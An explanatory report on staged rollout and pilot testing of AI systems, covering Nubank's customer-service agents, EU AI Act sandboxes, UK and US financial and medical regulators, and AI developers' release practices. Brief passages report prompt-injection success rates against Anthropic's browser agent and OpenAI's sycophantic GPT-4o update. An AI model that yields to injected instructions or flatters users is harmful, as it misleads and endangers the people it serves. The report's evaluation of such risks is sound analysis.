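Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has customer-service agents that can look up deliveries and order replacement cards. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), written by Nubank staff, reports that new versions start with 1 to 5% of traffic. The bank then monitors customer satisfaction, the share of cases customers resolve without a human, transfers to staff and errors. For its card-delivery agent, Nubank used automatic graders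 to discard unpromising variants, then launched each of the remaining ten at 1% and increased their share.

Satisfaction here is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would advise against it. All figures are in percentage points, and the gains come from A/B tests.

| Agent | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
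|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

The card-delivery gains were measured against a legacy system that could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, so some improvement was to be expected. Gupta and colleagues also note that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult or frustrated customers to staff. Transfers may therefore explain part of an agent's score, and the agent and human experts are not being compared on equally difficult cases.

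Nubank now tries new versions of its AI agent on simulated customers before live testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI plays the customer and others make up the results when the agent uses its tools. The paper comes from Nubank and Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator and so has an interest in its success.

The simulation was a rough guide to live results. Across four versions of the card-delivery agent, it ranked the best and worst correctly but reversed the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is not statistically significant with only four versions (p = 0.26). Simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

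It was still useful for choosing what to test. Nubank used it to find the version of the card-management agent that made the fewest unnecessary transfers to staff. In the A/B test that followed, self-service was 4.9 points higher and satisfaction 36.7 points higher than with the card-delivery agent. Nubank then made the card-management agent available to its customers in Brazil.

Later, the team compared 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose an openly available model, Qwen3.5. In simulation, this model failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model in use, and the team reduced these failures before any customer used the new model. In the live test, self-service rose by 8.8 points and satisfaction did not change significantly.

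The simulator does not test what happens behind the agent's tools, so it would miss a duplicate order or a change saved to the wrong record. The live measures miss other harms. A customer may happily accept a debt repayment plan and default on it six months later. Someone whose personal data the agent reveals to another person is not surveyed about that conversation, and a customer who gives up without asking for a human may look like a success. Nubank's automatic graders check for certain mistakes, such as mishandled card replacements, but they agreed with human experts only 73 to 89% of the time on the four checks for which Gupta and colleagues give results. Even an 11% error rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, far too many to pick out a failure that happens once.

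A random 1% of traffic is a better sample of what typical customers ask than five volunteer branches. The later steps carry more risk. If Nubank saw no serious failures at 5% and then moved straight to all its traffic for the same length of time, the stage-size rule would allow up to 60 expected failures, and possibly none of them would show up in the satisfaction or self-service figures.

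## What regulators and AI developers require

None of the main schemes in Europe and the United States would require the invented bank to expand its agent in stages, or set the number of clean conversations it needs before each stage. Regulators have written detailed rules about consent, incidents and time limits, but they mostly let whoever runs a trial decide its size and the standard for success. AI developers set their own conditions for wider access, which depend more on what a model can do in laboratory tests than on how it behaved in a pilot.

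### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, offers two ways to try a system on real people before it goes on the market. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority advises and supervises a developer for a limited time, and the work may include a test under real conditions. Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox of systems the Act classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The invented bank's agent does neither, so Article 60 would not apply to its pilot, but the bank could still apply to join a sandbox.

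*Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article before this year's amendments, lists the conditions for a test. The provider, usually the system's developer, sends a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last six months, and the provider may extend it by another six if it explains why. Qualified people must oversee the system and be able to reverse or disregard its decisions. The provider remains liable for any damage.

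Even a year is a short time in which to detect rare failures. At the pilot's pace of 500 conversations a day, six months without a serious failure would still be consistent with about 330 a year in the rollout, and twelve months with about 170. If customers took 200 days on average to notice bad advice, they would have noticed only about a third of such failures after six months, and just over half after twelve.

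People must also agree to take part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the provider has to tell them, including the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible. Consent is a good protection, but it limits the test to volunteers, and the system may make fewer errors with them than with other people. Providers could at least record who refuses, though the Act does not require it.

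The rule on reversibility has a similar drawback. A bank that tests an agent only on refunds it can cancel protects its customers but learns little about how the agent would handle irreversible transfers.

The Act defines a testing plan as a document that describes the test's aims, methods, population, area, duration and monitoring. The Act sets no minimum number of cases and does not require a comparison group. The provider chooses the sites. The authority may object to a weak plan, but the Act gives it no statistical standard for judging one.

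During the test, the provider must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the provider cannot reduce the danger immediately, it must suspend or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning. But the provider does not have to report smaller errors that might reveal a problem earlier. It is also unclear whether a customer's loss from bad pension advice would count as serious harm to property.

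The provider must report the test's outcome to the authority but need not tell anyone else. It must also register the test, but under Article 71 the public can see the entry only if the provider agrees. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many tests have unpublished results, although they can do this for registered medical trials.

#### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these provisions in July. It extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, which previously fell outside it. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in other regulated products, such as cars and aircraft. The provider and the authority must agree on a plan for these tests, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60a borrows conditions from Article 60 but omits the one about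 reversing the system's decisions, perhaps because some actions, such as a car's turn into traffic, cannot be undone. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems as well, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. Providers can therefore test systems against these obligations before they become binding.

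#### Inside a sandbox

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the provider and the authority to agree on a plan for each sandbox project. The authority can suspend testing if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

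When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and what both sides learned. Other authorities must take this report "positively into account" when they judge whether the system complies with the law. That gives a completed sandbox some weight as evidence, although the Act does not specify what a project must demonstrate. Under the Commission's draft rules of December 2025, an exit report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, in which a provider formally states that its system complies (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*). The public sees an exit report only if the provider and the authority both agree, but authorities must publish yearly reports or summaries that cover incidents and lessons.

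Few sandboxes have produced anything to report. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one running and 16 of the 27 member states had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on the experience. The guidelines help other companies comply with the Act, but they do not report how often the 12 systems failed.

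### Banks in Britain and the United States

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. The FCA chooses from the firms that apply, and those chosen work with its staff and a technical partner, Advai. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) announced two groups of about five to ten firms each, and allowed for more depending on how well the applicants represented the sector.

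Retail Banker International (2026) named the eight firms in the second group, which include Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian and the payments company GoCardless. They began testing in April 2026 and were due to finish by the end of the year. The trials involve real customers and range from investment guidance to money-laundering checks. They also cover payments made by agents, which is close to the invented bank's case.

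The FCA has not yet published results from either group. It first promised an evaluation at the end of a roughly 12-month process, and now plans to publish the report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, a bank outside the scheme can learn from it that large competitors are testing agents, but not whether the tests went well.

In April 2026, US regulators replaced the single framework for models that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for a bank to validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This is the closest the guidance comes to describing a pilot. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and considering further analysis before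 extending the model to a new purpose. A bank that followed this advice would test several of the premises behind expanding a model's use.

But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the guidance does not cover the invented bank's agent. The guidance is also not binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

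American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepted that the old framework suited language models poorly, but objected that the agencies had removed it without replacing it. The OCC (2026) has since filled part of the gap with a framework to help examiners assess generative and agentic systems. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, monitoring and recovery from failures, but it gives examiners considerations to weigh rather than pass-or-fail rules for banks.

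*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a common set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Some state officials also want binding law. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

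### Medical devices and planned changes

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Its first group of products included software to help write radiology reports and a service that monitors hospitals' AI for declining performance. The regulator, the companies and the health service worked on what evidence should be required for such products, partly through simulated cases. Taking part does not give a product approval for sale. The findings the MHRA published in 2025 mainly concern how to test and regulate such products. They do not show how often the products harm patients, and the Airlock was too small to measure that.

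The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further on changes to a system after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

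Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe each intended change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol has to set the test data and the passing score in advance. For a program that detects sepsis, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model every year on data from recent patients and use the new version only if it detects at least as many cases in a fixed test set without raising more false alarms. A change beyond the plan, such as using a program approved for adults on children, would generally need a new application.

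This makes the gate explicit, which is rare in pilots. The manufacturer must also explain whether a change will be the same at every hospital or tailored to each one. But like shadow mode, a test on stored records can't show how doctors respond to the new version. The approach also suits decision aids with one measurable task better than agents, whose developers may not be able to list the next year's changes in advance.

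### Hotels

None of these schemes is specific to hotels, and a hotel that pilots an agent on its guests is subject mainly to general law. In the EU, the AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Data protection law covers guests' records, and consumer law covers misleading statements about prices or cancellations. The Act classifies AI that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not an agent that books rooms. Hotels can therefore expand an agent as fast as they like, and mistakes about bookings are usually easy to correct afterwards. An agent that can open doors or reveal which room a guest is in would deserve more caution than the law on AI requires.

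### AI developers since GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published only a much smaller version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse, and outside researchers studied the versions they had.

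By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also published a sensible comparison between the full model and the version released in August. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found each version's articles, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger.

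The release had several weaknesses as a staged deployment. Each stage involved a different model, so people's experience with a weak version was only indirect evidence about a stronger one. OpenAI also could not withdraw a model after publishing it, because anyone could keep a copy. It did not fully control the pace either, since two graduate students published their own model of the same size in August.

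OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their most capable models on their own servers, so they can withdraw access. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, went through something close to an ordinary pilot. In August 2025, Anthropic offered it to 1,000 volunteers among subscribers to its Max plan, which cost at least $100 a month. In Anthropic's earlier tests, 23.6% of prompt injections against the agent succeeded without its new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services.

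Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers in November and to its other paying customers in December. By then it had a new model and further defences, and reported that about 1% of attacks in a newer test succeeded. The improvement was a good reason to expand, but much of the pilot's evidence came from an older system. Anthropic had promised to expand as its confidence grew, but did not publish the attack rate or the number of clean sessions it would require before expanding.

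#### Safety frameworks

The leading companies' safety frameworks deal with much larger harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a model that reaches a "high" level of capability in certain dangerous areas needs adequate safeguards before release. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied safeguards to capabilities in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors continued.

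These gates apply before a model's first release. The frameworks do not specify how many users a model should serve without incident before the company releases it more widely. That is reasonable for the harms they cover, because a company cannot wait for somebody to build a weapon before judging its safeguards. The frameworks provide little guidance on ordinary failures, such as bad advice or an unauthorised payment. For those, the companies depend on release processes like the one OpenAI tightened after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

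A limited release can also be a safeguard. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Restricting access to defenders may well have been the safest way to use the model. But the defenders' good conduct is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with it, so Anthropic would need separate evidence about its safeguards against hostile users before a wider release.

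Limited access inside a company can be more informative. For example, OpenAI paused its long-running model after employees' use exposed faults, though no framework required it to publish such a detailed account of the episode. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but does not require them to release models in stages.

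### The schemes compared

A dash in the table means that the scheme's main published text sets no general rule.

| Scheme | Who chooses the sites or users? | Sample size or comparison | Harms to record | What stops the trial or release? | Must a changed system be tested again? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Provider and authority, in an agreed plan | — | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Authority, if nobody can reduce a significant risk | — | Yearly reports are; exit reports only by agreement |
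| EU real-world test (Article 60) | Provider, in a plan the authority approves | — | Serious incidents | Provider, if it cannot reduce the danger | — | No, but the authority receives them |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Firms apply and the FCA selects | — | — | — | — | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
| US guidance for banks, excluding generative and agentic AI | Bank | Outputs compared with real outcomes | Material errors and persistent deviations | Bank's own judgement | Depends on the change; new uses may need more analysis | No |
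| UK AI Airlock | MHRA selects the products | Varies by project | Varies by project | Varies by project | — | Yes, for the first group |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer chooses test data, subject to FDA review | Fixed in each plan | Measures in the plan, plus injuries and malfunctions under general law | A version that fails its test stays out of use | Yes | Summaries of plans, not all test results |
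| AI developers' safety frameworks | Developer | — | Severe misuse and, in some cases, loss of control | Inadequate safeguards for the model's capabilities | If it may have become much more capable | In part, usually at release |

The EU requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after it goes on the market. If the system continues to learn, the provider can avoid repeating the assessment for some changes by describing them beforehand, as with the FDA's plans. But a provider that rewrites an agent's instructions halfway through a six-month test can still report a single result for both versions.

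The FDA's plans come closest to the gates described in the previous section because they set the passing score before anyone sees the result. This is possible because each plan covers a single device. A regulator could not sensibly set one sample size for a loan model, a chatbot and a driverless bus, but it could require every organisation to state, before the trial begins, its own sample size, its comparison and the result that would stop the expansion.

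### Benefits and criticisms

The best argument for these schemes is that someone outside the organisation sees the plan before the trial and the outcome after it. A head of customer service who wants a rollout will find it harder to redefine success if the regulator already has the original definition. The schemes also let regulators learn about systems before they are widely used. Several respondents told the FCA that firms' AI projects often work technically but stall because it is unclear what the rules allow. A supervised trial could get useful systems into use sooner, and give firms a reason to test them on real customers with protections they might otherwise have skipped.

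The published evidence of success is weaker. Marcelin cites studies in which earlier sandboxes for financial technology reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment. Both benefit companies, but a sandbox could produce them without making customers any safer. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

#### Small groups of volunteers

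A regulator can learn a lot about how to run a trial from the eight firms in the FCA's second group, but little about how often AI goes wrong in finance. If all eight succeeded and were a random sample of firms, a true failure rate as high as 31% among all firms would still be consistent with that result at the usual 5% significance level (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The sample is also not random, because firms that volunteer to show a regulator their systems are probably better prepared than those that don't.

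The FCA could reduce this bias by inviting firms that did not apply, but it cannot easily require them to risk their customers' money in an experiment. Collecting the same measures from ordinary deployments after the trials end would be more practical.

#### Unclear criteria for success

The FCA's respondents asked whether a system is ready when it is right 90% of the time or needs to reach 95%, and whether matching human staff is enough. If accuracy meant the share of conversations handled correctly, the invented bank would mishandle a million conversations a year at 90% and 500,000 at 95%. Neither figure would show how many of those errors were serious.

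Matching human staff is a better standard for most purposes, but it is hard to test when failures are rare. If the bank's employees cause one serious failure in 100,000 conversations, it would take 300,000 conversations without one to show that the agent is no worse. That is 600 days at the pilot's pace, longer than Article 60 allows and more than twice as long as the FCA's second round of tests. Requiring that much evidence would in effect prohibit the agent. A regulator that approved it after a few months without a serious failure would be relying on other grounds, such as a strict limit on what the agent can do. It would be more honest to state those grounds than to imply that the pilot had shown the agent to be as safe as staff.

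#### Pressure to expand

The AI Act's sandboxes are supposed to protect people and speed up access to the market. Authorities must use their discretion to support innovation. Protection and speed can conflict when a promising local company has disappointing results, and Marcelin reports a concern that providers will choose the least strict country. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also notes that a sandbox has to attract providers. An authority that stops many trials may soon have none to supervise. The Commission is supposed to set common rules to prevent countries from competing for providers by being less strict.

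AI developers face the pressure more directly, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that will earn money from it. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it must first confirm that the risk has changed and make the adjustment public. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its change of policy. One company's restraint may indeed achieve little if its rivals release equally capable models, but this reasoning means that a competitor's decision can lead a company to release a model it would have held back based on its own evidence.
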